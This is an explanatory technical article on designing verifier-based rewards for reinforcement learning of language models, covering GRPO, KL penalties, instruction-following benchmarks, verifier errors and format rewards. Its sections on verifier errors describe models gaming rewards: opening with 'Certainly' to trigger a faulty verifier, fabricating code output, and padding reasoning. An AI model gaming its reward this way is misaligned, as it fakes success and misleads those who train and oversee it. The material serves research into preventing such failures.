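# Reward design for training language models to follow checkable instructions and give verifiable answers

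## Checkable instructions and reinforcement learning with a verifier

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict the next token, a word or part of one, across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, in stages together called post-training, to answer questions and follow directions. One of these stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable.

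For years the usual scorer was a reward model, a second neural network trained on human judgments about which of two responses was better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces it with a verifier, a program that tests each response against a fixed rule and returns a score. A binary verifier returns only pass or fail, usually written as 1 or 0. The rule may cover the content of a response, such as whether a sum is right, or its form, such as its length or use of capital letters. Many prompts call for both, and the designer of the reward must decide what each test accepts and how much it counts toward the score. Those choices matter because the scores are the only information about the task that reaches the training algorithm.

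### One task and its three checks

A prompt might ask how many jars a shop has if it has 17 boxes of 6 jars and 5 loose jars. The prompt also requires the model to reason inside think tags, give its answer inside answer tags, and use only lowercase letters. In a good response, the model calculates 17 × 6 = 102 and 102 + 5 = 107 between the think tags, then writes "the shop has 107 jars" between the answer tags.

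Three separate programs can score this response. The first extracts the number from the answer tags and compares it with 107 to determine the correctness reward. The second searches the answer for capital letters. The lowercase rule is a compliance instruction, which is an instruction about how to respond that a program can check, and the score for following it is the compliance reward. The third looks for the tags, which are called reasoning delimiters, and the score for using them properly is the format reward. In this example, the lowercase rule applies only to the text inside the answer tags. Whether such a rule should also cover the reasoning is a separate design choice.

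A response can easily pass one check and fail another. "The shop has 107 jars" has the right number in the right place but breaks the lowercase rule with its capital "T", while "the shop has 102 jars" follows every instruction but gets the sum wrong. A response that leaves out the answer tags fails the delimiter check and may also fail the correctness check, because the program may have no number to extract.

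Correctness and compliance also differ in what the program checks the response against. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on post-training, separates problems that have a single ground-truth answer from problems where a checking function can approve many different solutions. Mathematics problems usually belong to the first group, where a reference value fixes the content of the answer. For example, the sum of the primes below 20 must be 77. Code and instruction following belong to the second group. A unit test runs a submitted program on known inputs and passes it if it returns the expected outputs, however it is written. The lowercase check is looser still. A checking function constrains only the property it tests, so any lowercase response passes, even if it has nothing to do with jars.

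### From scores to an update

Most RLVR work now starts from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate a response's expected reward. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares responses to the same prompt with one another.

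A training step begins with sampling. The current model answers one prompt several times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. Each answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64; *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model of that name, used 16. The verifier then scores every rollout, and GRPO converts the scores into advantages, the numbers that say how strongly the update should raise or lower the probability of each rollout:

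$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all $G$ rollouts in the group. Suppose the model answers the jar question four times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it passes all three checks and 0 otherwise.

| Answer text | Number is 107 | Lowercase | Tags | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
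| the shop has 107 jars | yes | yes | yes | 1 | +1.73 |
| The shop has 107 jars | yes | no | yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| the shop has 102 jars | no | yes | yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| the shop has 107 jars (no answer tags) | none found | yes | no | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from it are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each of the three failures. Their average is 0.1875, and the square root of that is the population standard deviation, 0.433. Dividing 0.75 by 0.433 gives an advantage of +1.73 for the success, and dividing −0.25 by it gives −0.58 for each failure. The sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, would give +1.5 and −0.5. The advantages sum to zero either way.

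With outcome rewards of this kind, GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. In the second row, the model did its arithmetic correctly but then wrote a capital T, so the update lowers the probability of the correct arithmetic as well as the T. Training distinguishes the two only over many groups, because correct arithmetic also appears in successful rollouts, while the capital T never does.

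The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits each change by removing the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large open training system, calculates that at the common setting of 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012.

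### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

If all four rollouts pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the numerator of the formula is zero throughout. The group teaches nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a more general statement for binary rewards. When $k$ of $G$ rollouts pass, the update for that prompt points from the failing rollouts towards the passing ones, and a single factor multiplies it:

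$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

This is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.433 when a quarter of the group passes, 0.5 (the maximum) when half passes, and 0 when all pass or all fail.

By this result, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups in which nearly all rollouts agree than they would otherwise have, but evenly split groups still get the most. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), observes that the division favours questions with near-unanimous rollouts, since a small divisor makes advantages large. A lone success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of 3.87, against 1 for each success in an even split. But there is only one such success, and the group's factor is 0.24, about half that of an even split. Without the division the factor would be $\sigma^2$, and the group with one success would count for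 less than a quarter as much as the even one. Some later recipes omit the division, including the one in *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open family of models.

Unanimous groups, in which all samples pass or all fail, are common. If a model passes with probability $p$ and the samples are independent, a group of $G$ samples is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a pass rate of 5%, that is about 66% for groups of 8 and about 4% for groups of 64. Bay and Yearick estimate from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of 8 would be unanimous overall. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a training run in which 60.7% of groups were unanimous.

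The usual remedy for groups whose answers all receive the same reward is to discard them and keep sampling until groups with mixed rewards fill the batch. When *DAPO* added this filter as the last in a series of changes, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50. The earlier changes may have contributed to this gain, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that filtering strengthened the training signal without necessarily improving accuracy. Filtering is easier to justify as a way to save computation than as a way to improve the model.

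This matters to reward designers because the scoring rule can itself give every response the same score. Under the all-or-nothing rule above, a model that begins every sentence with a capital letter would score 0, 0, 0, 0 on the jar question. Even if half of its sums were right, the update would not distinguish them from the wrong ones.

### Staying close to the starting model

A verifier measures a handful of properties, and an update that improves those can damage others that nobody is measuring. The standard safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, wrote the objective as

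$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big]$$

where $v(x,y)$ is the verifier's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it.

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, adds this penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from each rollout's reward, so the advantages depend only on the scores. The penalty for each token is $\rho - \ln\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, $\rho$ is 0.125 and the penalty is 1.20, which becomes 0.048 after multiplying by *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04.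 *DeepSeek-R1* used a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to its starting point.

Researchers disagree about how strongly to penalize a model for drifting from its starting point. Lambert and colleagues tested a range of penalty coefficients and found that lower ones allowed more drift. More drift typically went with a lower average across their benchmarks, though in one set of runs the model that drifted furthest had the highest average. Extra drift did not reliably raise verified scores on their mathematics sets either. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* reports that GRPO with a small coefficient moved towards shorter and less thorough responses, which it classes as reward hacking (raising the reward without doing what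 the reward was meant to measure). *DAPO* drops the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began.

*DAPO* reports results on competition mathematics, where nearly all that matters is a correct final integer. The *Tülu 3* team wanted a general assistant, so they also tracked knowledge, coding, safety and chat. Compliance instructions are closer to the *Tülu 3* case, because a program that checks for capital letters measures very little of what makes a response good.

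*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that training with GRPO and a KL penalty makes a model more likely than the reference model to produce outputs that pass the verifier.

### How instruction following became a training signal

Instruction following had no equivalent of the answer keys in mathematics until *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark. Human graders were slow and inconsistent, model graders made mistakes, and neither had a clear standard for judging an instruction such as "write with a funny tone". IFEval uses only "verifiable instructions", meaning those for which a simple deterministic program can decide whether a response complies. Its 25 types include word counts, required and forbidden keywords, JSON output, a ban on commas, and the rule in the jar example that the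 entire response be in English and in lowercase.

The benchmark has 541 prompts, each with one or more such instructions. The team attached randomly chosen instructions to base prompts, removed illogical combinations, rephrased the rest for variety and checked every prompt by hand. In November 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions but satisfied every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. A looser score also tries the check after removing bold and italic marks, the first line or the last line, so that an opening pleasantry does not count as a failure. By this score, GPT-4 satisfied every instruction in 79.3% of the prompts.

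A program that scores responses on a test can also supply the reward during training. Lambert and colleagues, working mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and applied it to 29,946 prompts. Half came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and the other 14,973 combined ordinary requests with IFEval-style instructions. The team trained with PPO, not GRPO, and gave a reward of 10 for each verified response and 0 for any other. Lambert recalls that the method was nearly called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The word "verifiable" also covers checks that many different responses can satisfy.

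The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval and from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K. Some runs reached 84.8 on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse elsewhere. Each prompt in this mixture had either a reference answer or a set of instructions to check, whereas the jar question needs both.

*DeepSeek-R1* made the approach famous. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained directly after pretraining by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The layout in the jar example comes from that model's prompt template, which asked for think tags and answer tags. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to use such training successfully, after which the rest of the industry adopted it. The training covered checkable instructions as well as mathematics. *Olmo 3* used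 roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat for reinforcement learning, during which its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 75.9 to 88.2 on IFEval.

### IFBench and the problem of familiar instructions

A benchmark is harder to interpret when models have been trained on the types of instruction it tests. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 instruction types rather than the general skill of following instructions, and built IFBench to test this.

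IFBench has 300 test prompts and 58 new constraints in seven categories, each constraint with its own checking function. Most of the constraints were added to real user requests withheld from public release, so that both would be unfamiliar, and human annotators confirmed that each pairing made sense. Many of the constraints are deliberately awkward. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, another allows only words whose length is a prime number, and another forbids consecutive words from sharing a first letter.

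Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 82.4 on IFEval but 28.9 on IFBench. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model from the same family using RLVR with a wider range of instructions, it scored 92.2 on IFEval but still only 44.6 on IFBench.

They attribute the gap to overfitting. Part of it must also come from difficulty, because writing in prime-length words is harder than avoiding commas, and comparing two benchmarks cannot separate the two causes. A narrower experiment comes closer to separating them. The team trained models on familiar instructions but drew the numbers in them from a different range than the test used. For example, the maximum number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. These models consistently did worse than models trained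 on the tested range. Both groups trained on the same rule, so its difficulty cannot explain the difference.

Scores have risen a long way since. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 at the top with 83.3%. The ranking still follows general ability only loosely. Ai2 (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7, then near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index, was among a group of Claude models scoring between 54.3% and 58.6%, well behind Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview at 77.2%. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis attributed this to what laboratories train for, since work on coding and tool use rarely improves instruction following as a by-product. His explanation is an interpretation of the scores and has not been tested in a controlled experiment, but *Olmo 3* reports a result consistent with it. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo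 3 reasoning model rose from 28.3 to 41.6 on IFBench during reinforcement learning that included checkable instructions.

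## How a binary verifier decides, and how its errors enter training

Binary verifiers follow much the same steps wherever a question has a reference answer. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes them for Guru, a training set of about 92,000 problems in six fields. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a fixed place, such as a LaTeX box, an answer tag or a JSON block. The verifier extracts the text there, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form) and compares it with the reference. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

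In the jar question, the answer tags hold a sentence, "the shop has 107 jars", so the program must extract the number. A rule that takes the first number works here but returns 17 for "17 boxes and 5 loose jars make 107". A rule that takes the last number returns 5 for "107 jars, 5 of them loose". The program must then normalise the number so that "107.0" matches "107", and the designer must decide whether "one hundred and seven" should count too. Algebraic answers need more normalisation, since 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number but different strings. Cheng and colleagues use a symbolic mathematics program for such cases.

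For coding problems, Guru gives a reward of 1 only if the program passes every unit test. Science answers are often too open-ended for either method, so Guru uses a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to judge whether the response implies the reference answer.

### Checks on case, length, keywords and structure

Compliance checks test the response directly, without a reference answer. A lowercase check compares the text with a lowercase copy of itself, and any difference means that the original had a capital letter. A length check splits the text at spaces and counts the pieces, so "well-known" is one word. A keyword check searches for the required word, and needs a rule for whether "jars" counts as "jar". To check structure, the program can count the lines that begin with a bullet, or pass the text to a JSON parser, which returns either an object or an error.

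Each of these checks can be strict or loose. A strict check tests the response exactly as the model wrote it. IFEval's loose score also tests seven edited copies, made by removing the emphasis marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and passes the response if any of the eight versions complies. For example, if the instruction is to use only lowercase, a response with "Sure, here is the answer:" on its first line and lowercase text after it fails the strict check because of the capital "S" but passes the loose one, which also tests the response without that line.

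The same leniency can let a real failure pass. A 210-word response to a 200-word limit passes the loose check if its last line has 15 words. An evaluation can report both the strict and loose scores, but a designer who wants a single pass-or-fail reward has to choose one. Under a loose reward, responses with and without the unwanted opening line score the same, so training doesn't push the model to drop it.

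### False accepts and false rejects

A verifier can wrongly pass a response that should fail (a false accept) or wrongly fail one that should pass (a false reject). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of these errors and found that whether a verifier leans toward false accepts or false rejects depends largely on what it tests and who built it.

Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers, and on general science questions only 35% to 58%. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, most often with an unexpected language, format or notation. Acceptance also depends heavily on settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten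 but equivalent answers. The audit that compared these configurations also found a checker that wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

Unit tests tend instead to err by accepting wrong programs, because a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Language models used as judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On one mathematics benchmark, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Researchers have also got some judges to accept a response that consisted of a single colon.

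These rates count only mistakes in applying the rule, not cases where the rule itself checks too little, such as the lowercase response that has nothing to do with jars.

### Instructions that code cannot judge

A simple program can't decide whether a letter sounds warm. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) therefore use code to check "hard" constraints on length, format and keywords, and a language model to check "soft" ones, such as style and content. The language model in their method, VerIF, is QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before giving a verdict. Their preliminary tests supported this split, since the language model did particularly badly on length and keyword constraints, where it has to count.

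The training set, VerInstruct, has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and 77.7% of the constraints are soft. The code returns 1 if the response meets every hard constraint, and QwQ returns 1 if it meets every soft one. The reward is the average of the two, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Peng and colleagues trained an early version of Tülu 3, from before its preference training and reinforcement learning, and then removed parts of the verifier to see what each contributed.

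| Verifier used in training | IFEval (strict) | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard, QwQ for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ for everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ for soft only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Multi-IF tests instructions over several turns of conversation, and CFBench mixes hard and soft constraints. The full method also beat the finished Tülu 3 model, which scored 79.7 on IFEval. Code alone raised the score on IFEval, which is graded by code, but lowered the CFBench score below that of the starting model. Using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge instead of QwQ (last row) gave lower scores on all three benchmarks. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as QwQ but doesn't reason at length before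 judging.

A reasoning judge is slow. Scoring one batch with QwQ took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs, roughly 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter replacement on QwQ's verdicts, which scored a batch in 120 seconds on one GPU. The model trained with this replacement scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 for the model trained with QwQ.

### What random errors do to the reward

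Suppose a verifier passes a fraction $a$ of bad responses and fails a fraction $b$ of good ones, and that the errors strike at random. A good response then earns 1 with probability $1-b$, and a bad one earns 1 with probability $a$. The expected difference between them is

$$(1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

With a perfect verifier, the difference between the average scores of good and bad responses is 1. If the verifier passes 10% of bad responses and fails 20% of good ones, it shrinks to 0.7. This difference is Youden's index, $J$. When $J$ is positive, the update still favours good responses. When it is zero, the scores carry no information about which responses are good, and when it is negative, the update favours bad responses.

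GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the expected gap in advantage between good and bad responses is $J/\sigma$. Noise slows training most near the end, when most responses are good. When half of the responses are good, the errors in the example reduce the gap from 2.00 to 1.41, close to the 30% cut in $J$. When 95% are good, the gap falls from 4.59 to 1.65, or 64%, because the verifier's mistakes now cause most of the variation in the rewards.

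In this theory, random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as $J$ is positive. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with different error rates, and accuracy rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below. But real training has a limited budget, so a slower run can end with lower accuracy. A KL penalty also changes the prediction, because where the model ends up then depends on $J$.

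The two errors also harm training to different degrees. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues' model at $J=0.3$ reached 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 with a clean verifier. The formula suggests this is because false accepts add more noise when more responses are bad. If 90% of responses are bad, a verifier with $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$ gives an advantage gap of 0.62, while swapping the two rates gives 0.89.

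The effect of verifier errors also depends on whether they fall on single rollouts or on whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed 10% of the test results in different patterns. Reversing every result for a whole group lowered the best score only slightly, from 0.900 with clean training to 0.891. Reversing all the results of individual rollouts lowered it to 0.864, and reversing single test results lowered it to 0.854. The expected reward is the same in all three cases, but whole-group errors affect only 10% of groups. If each rollout in a group of eight instead has a 10% chance of reversal, 57% of groups contain at least one reversed rollout. Some of these comparisons rest on only two runs.

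### Errors that the model can learn to produce

The derivation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay fixed while the model changes. This assumption fails if the verifier's mistakes depend on something in the response. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added such mistakes to a verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They tuned the task so that their two models answered about 20% correctly at the start and reached 90% when trained with an error-free verifier.

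In one run, the verifier passed any response that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with the word and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic. But once every response contains the trigger, every response gets a reward of 1 and learning stops. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64.3%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model wrote Python-like code, which it could not run, and then made up the output.

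Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a trigger's "conditional advantage". They score responses with a perfect verifier, compute the advantages, and average them over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means these responses tend to be better than the rest of their group. In their experiments, triggers with a positive value tended to halt progress early. Triggers with a negative value caused collapse if they were common at the start and faded if they were rare.

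The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of training results. In another run, the verifier accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one, and progress stalled. The verifier was then changed to accept only answers on one side of the right one. This halved the range of false accepts, but the results got worse, especially for the larger model, probably because a one-sided error pushes every estimate in the same direction.

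Systematic false rejects did much less damage. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both still learned the arithmetic, but later. A model learns to avoid whatever triggers a false reject, which does little harm if it can still answer correctly in another way.

A language model used as a verifier can make such errors without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted them. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the scores it gave rose while the true scores fell. The best true score was 0.704, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the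 smaller one also accepted more wrong ones.

When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on every tenth step, the stalled runs mostly recovered, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to give correct answers alongside it.

### Accurate rewards against varied instructions

Adding soft constraints makes training more varied but the verifier less reliable. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether variety or reliability matters more in *Precision over Diversity*. They trained four models on VerInstruct with only its hard constraints, only its soft ones, or both. Code judged the hard constraints, Qwen3-32B judged the soft ones, and a response earned a reward of 1 only if it met every constraint. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks.

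| Starting model | Before | Hard only | Soft only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

Training on hard constraints beats training on soft ones for every model, with only 22.3% of the data. In the paper's table, training on a mixture of the two does slightly better than hard constraints alone for two of the four models, which contradicts the paper's claim that hard constraints consistently beat the mixture. Three of the five benchmarks also test only hard constraints, which favours the models trained on them.

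The evidence against the judge is stronger. Zeng and colleagues compared the verifiers with three experts' labels on responses to 200 prompts. On soft constraints, Qwen3-32B caught only 20.9% of the bad responses when it judged all the constraints at once. It passed the other 79.1%, so the expected reward gap between good and bad responses was at most 0.21. Judging one constraint at a time raised the share it caught to 54.7%. On hard constraints, the code caught 81.2% of bad responses.

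To isolate the effect of false accepts, the team trained on hard constraints and set the reward to 1 at random with probability $p$, which reduces the gap to $1-p$. Performance did not drop until $p$ passed 10%, as expected from the theory of random errors. At a noise level meant to match the judge's, the model trained on hard constraints did about as well on IFEval as the one trained on soft constraints. This is the paper's best evidence that accuracy, not the type of constraint, explains the difference.

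Their recommended recipe filters out prompts that never earned a reward in a short trial run and allows at most one soft constraint per prompt. The full recipe raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 64.79, and the filter alone raised it to 62.73. They attribute the gains to more precise rewards, but the filter also removes prompts that every rollout fails, so it may have helped mainly by filling batches with usable groups.

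The result seems to contradict Peng and colleagues, who found on the same dataset that code alone was clearly worse. However, Peng and colleagues stopped scoring the soft constraints but appear to have left them in the prompts, so the model could ignore most of the prompt without losing reward, whereas Zeng and colleagues trained on hard constraints alone. The two teams also used different judges, and neither ran the other's version.

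### Where studies of verifier noise disagree

Some studies in Gupta and Joshi's review report that training tolerates substantial noise. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with a verifier that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Zhu and Kang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They found correct answers in training data that earlier work had treated as entirely wrong. After they removed these, models trained on the remaining wrong answers performed 8% to 10% worse than models trained on clean data.

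Gupta and Joshi explain the difference between the two results by the type of error. Randomly reversed rewards give the model no pattern to learn. Zhu and Kang's wrong references came from a model's mistakes, so the verifier rewarded errors the model was inclined to make. Models still differ in how much random noise they tolerate, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed.

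Another open dispute is why random rewards can improve accuracy. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule strengthens reasoning patterns the model already has. Another is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for a Llama model. This affects much of the literature, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model.

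Gupta and Joshi also find conflicting advice on whether to minimise false accepts or maximise $J$, and cite Plesner and colleagues for the first view. In the revised version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues disclaim any general preference. Their test of unequal error rates could not show which type of error does more harm, because swapping the two rates left the distribution of advantages unchanged, except in groups with format penalties.

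### Rewarding the likelihood of the reference answer

Another option is to do without the verifier's verdict. After the model has written its reasoning $z$ for a prompt $x$, the trainer can compute the probability that it would write the reference answer $a^*$ next, and use the logarithm as the reward:

$$R = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared this logarithmic reward with a binary one on two sets of mathematics problems, using two 3-billion-parameter models. When the trained models always chose the most probable next token, the logarithmic reward did better in three of the four comparisons, but mostly by about a point. When the models sampled their answers at random, it did worse in all four. On the MATH dataset, for example, Llama scored 34.7% with the logarithmic reward and 41.4%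 with the binary one.

Models trained with the logarithmic reward were less confident in their mistakes. The logarithm heavily penalises a model that gives the right answer no chance, while a binary reward scores that model almost the same as one that gives the right answer a 1% chance.

Using the probability of the reference answer as the reward, rather than its logarithm, is equivalent on average to a binary reward for an exact match. This worked on short answers but failed on long ones. If an answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its total probability is less than one in a billion, so the reward is practically zero whatever the model does. The logarithm of that probability is about −21, which is still usable as a reward. But on long answers such as proofs, the logarithmic reward only matched ordinary supervised training on the reference answers, and the models' reasoning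 shrank to a few tokens.

Likelihood rewards suit questions with one short answer, where a binary verifier already works fairly well. They are a poor fit for compliance instructions because many texts can satisfy a rule such as "write only in lowercase", and a reward tied to one reference text would give little credit to the others.

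## Format rewards for reasoning delimiters

Reasoning delimiters show the verifier where the answer is. Without them, a program has no reliable way to identify which of the four numbers in "17 boxes make 102, and 5 more make 107" is the answer. Delimiters also let a program treat the reasoning separately, such as by hiding it from the user or exempting it from a lowercase check.

*DeepSeek-R1* justifies its format reward by the need to mark off the reasoning, which makes it easier to interpret and analyse. Its accuracy reward checks a mathematical answer in a set place, such as a box, or runs submitted code on test cases. Its format reward pays for reasoning inside think tags. The total gives both the same weight:

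$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

If the accuracy and format rewards are each 1 or 0, a response to the jar problem scores 2 when it is correct and properly tagged, and 1 when it is only one of these. The DeepSeek team required only this structure so that they could observe how the reasoning developed without steering its content. They used the separation between reasoning and final answer again when training the later R1 model, where one learned reward model scored helpfulness from the final summary alone and another scored safety from the whole response, including the reasoning.

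### Counting tags and matching a pattern

*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a generator of logic puzzles with an automatic checker, includes code for two common format rewards from Open-R1, a Hugging Face code library. The first, a tag count, adds 0.25 for each of the four think and answer tags that appears exactly once. The second, a pattern match, searches for an opening think tag, any text, a closing think tag, at most one space or line break, and then a complete answer block. The reward is the length of the matching text divided by the length of the whole response. A 200-character response that matches except for a 20-character greeting at the start therefore scores 0.9.

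Applied to versions of the jar response, the two rules give these scores:

| Response | Tag count | Pattern match |
|---|---|---|
| All four tags in order | 1.00 | 1 |
| Closing answer tag missing | 0.75 | 0 |
| Closing think tag missing | 0.75 | 0 |
| Answer block before think block | 1.00 | 0 |
| Blank line between the blocks | 1.00 | 0 |
| Opening think tag written twice | 0.75 | 1 |
| Four tags in order with nothing inside them | 1.00 | 1 |

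The tag count ignores order, so it gives full credit to a response that answers first and reasons afterwards. This is a serious gap because a model cannot use reasoning it has not yet written. The pattern match catches the wrong order, but it also rejects a harmless blank line.

Partial credit is useful early in training. If no rollout in a group has all four tags in order, the pattern match gives them all 0 and so provides no training signal about format. The tag count still gives a response with three tags a higher reward than one with two. Zhao and colleagues use both rules, each with a weight of 0.05, alongside a reward of 1.0 for solving the puzzle. With those weights, a missing closing tag lowers the reward by 0.0625 and the wrong order lowers it by 0.05. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) scores the think pair and the answer pair separately, so a response with a missing closing tag gets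 no credit for that pair.

Neither rule in the table checks for reasoning between the tags. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gives its format point only if the reasoning has at least 100 characters, to stop the model from writing a few words and then answering. The calculation "17 × 6 = 102, 102 + 5 = 107" has only 27 characters, so it would not earn the point. A model can also reach the minimum length with padding instead of reasoning.

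### Sums, gates and penalties

The designer must also decide how the format check affects the total reward. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models that take images as well as text, and weighted correctness at 0.9 and format at 0.1. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, uses the same two amounts but gives no reward unless the format is correct. A response must begin with a think tag and contain exactly one pair of think tags. After the reasoning, it must put a mathematical answer in a box or a program in a marked code block. A response that breaks any of these rules gets 0 and is not graded further. Otherwise it gets 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9.

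*R3S* (2026), which trains models to reason in several languages, uses the same three reward values of 0, 0.1 and 1, but its gate also requires the response to be in the target language and free of degenerate repetition.

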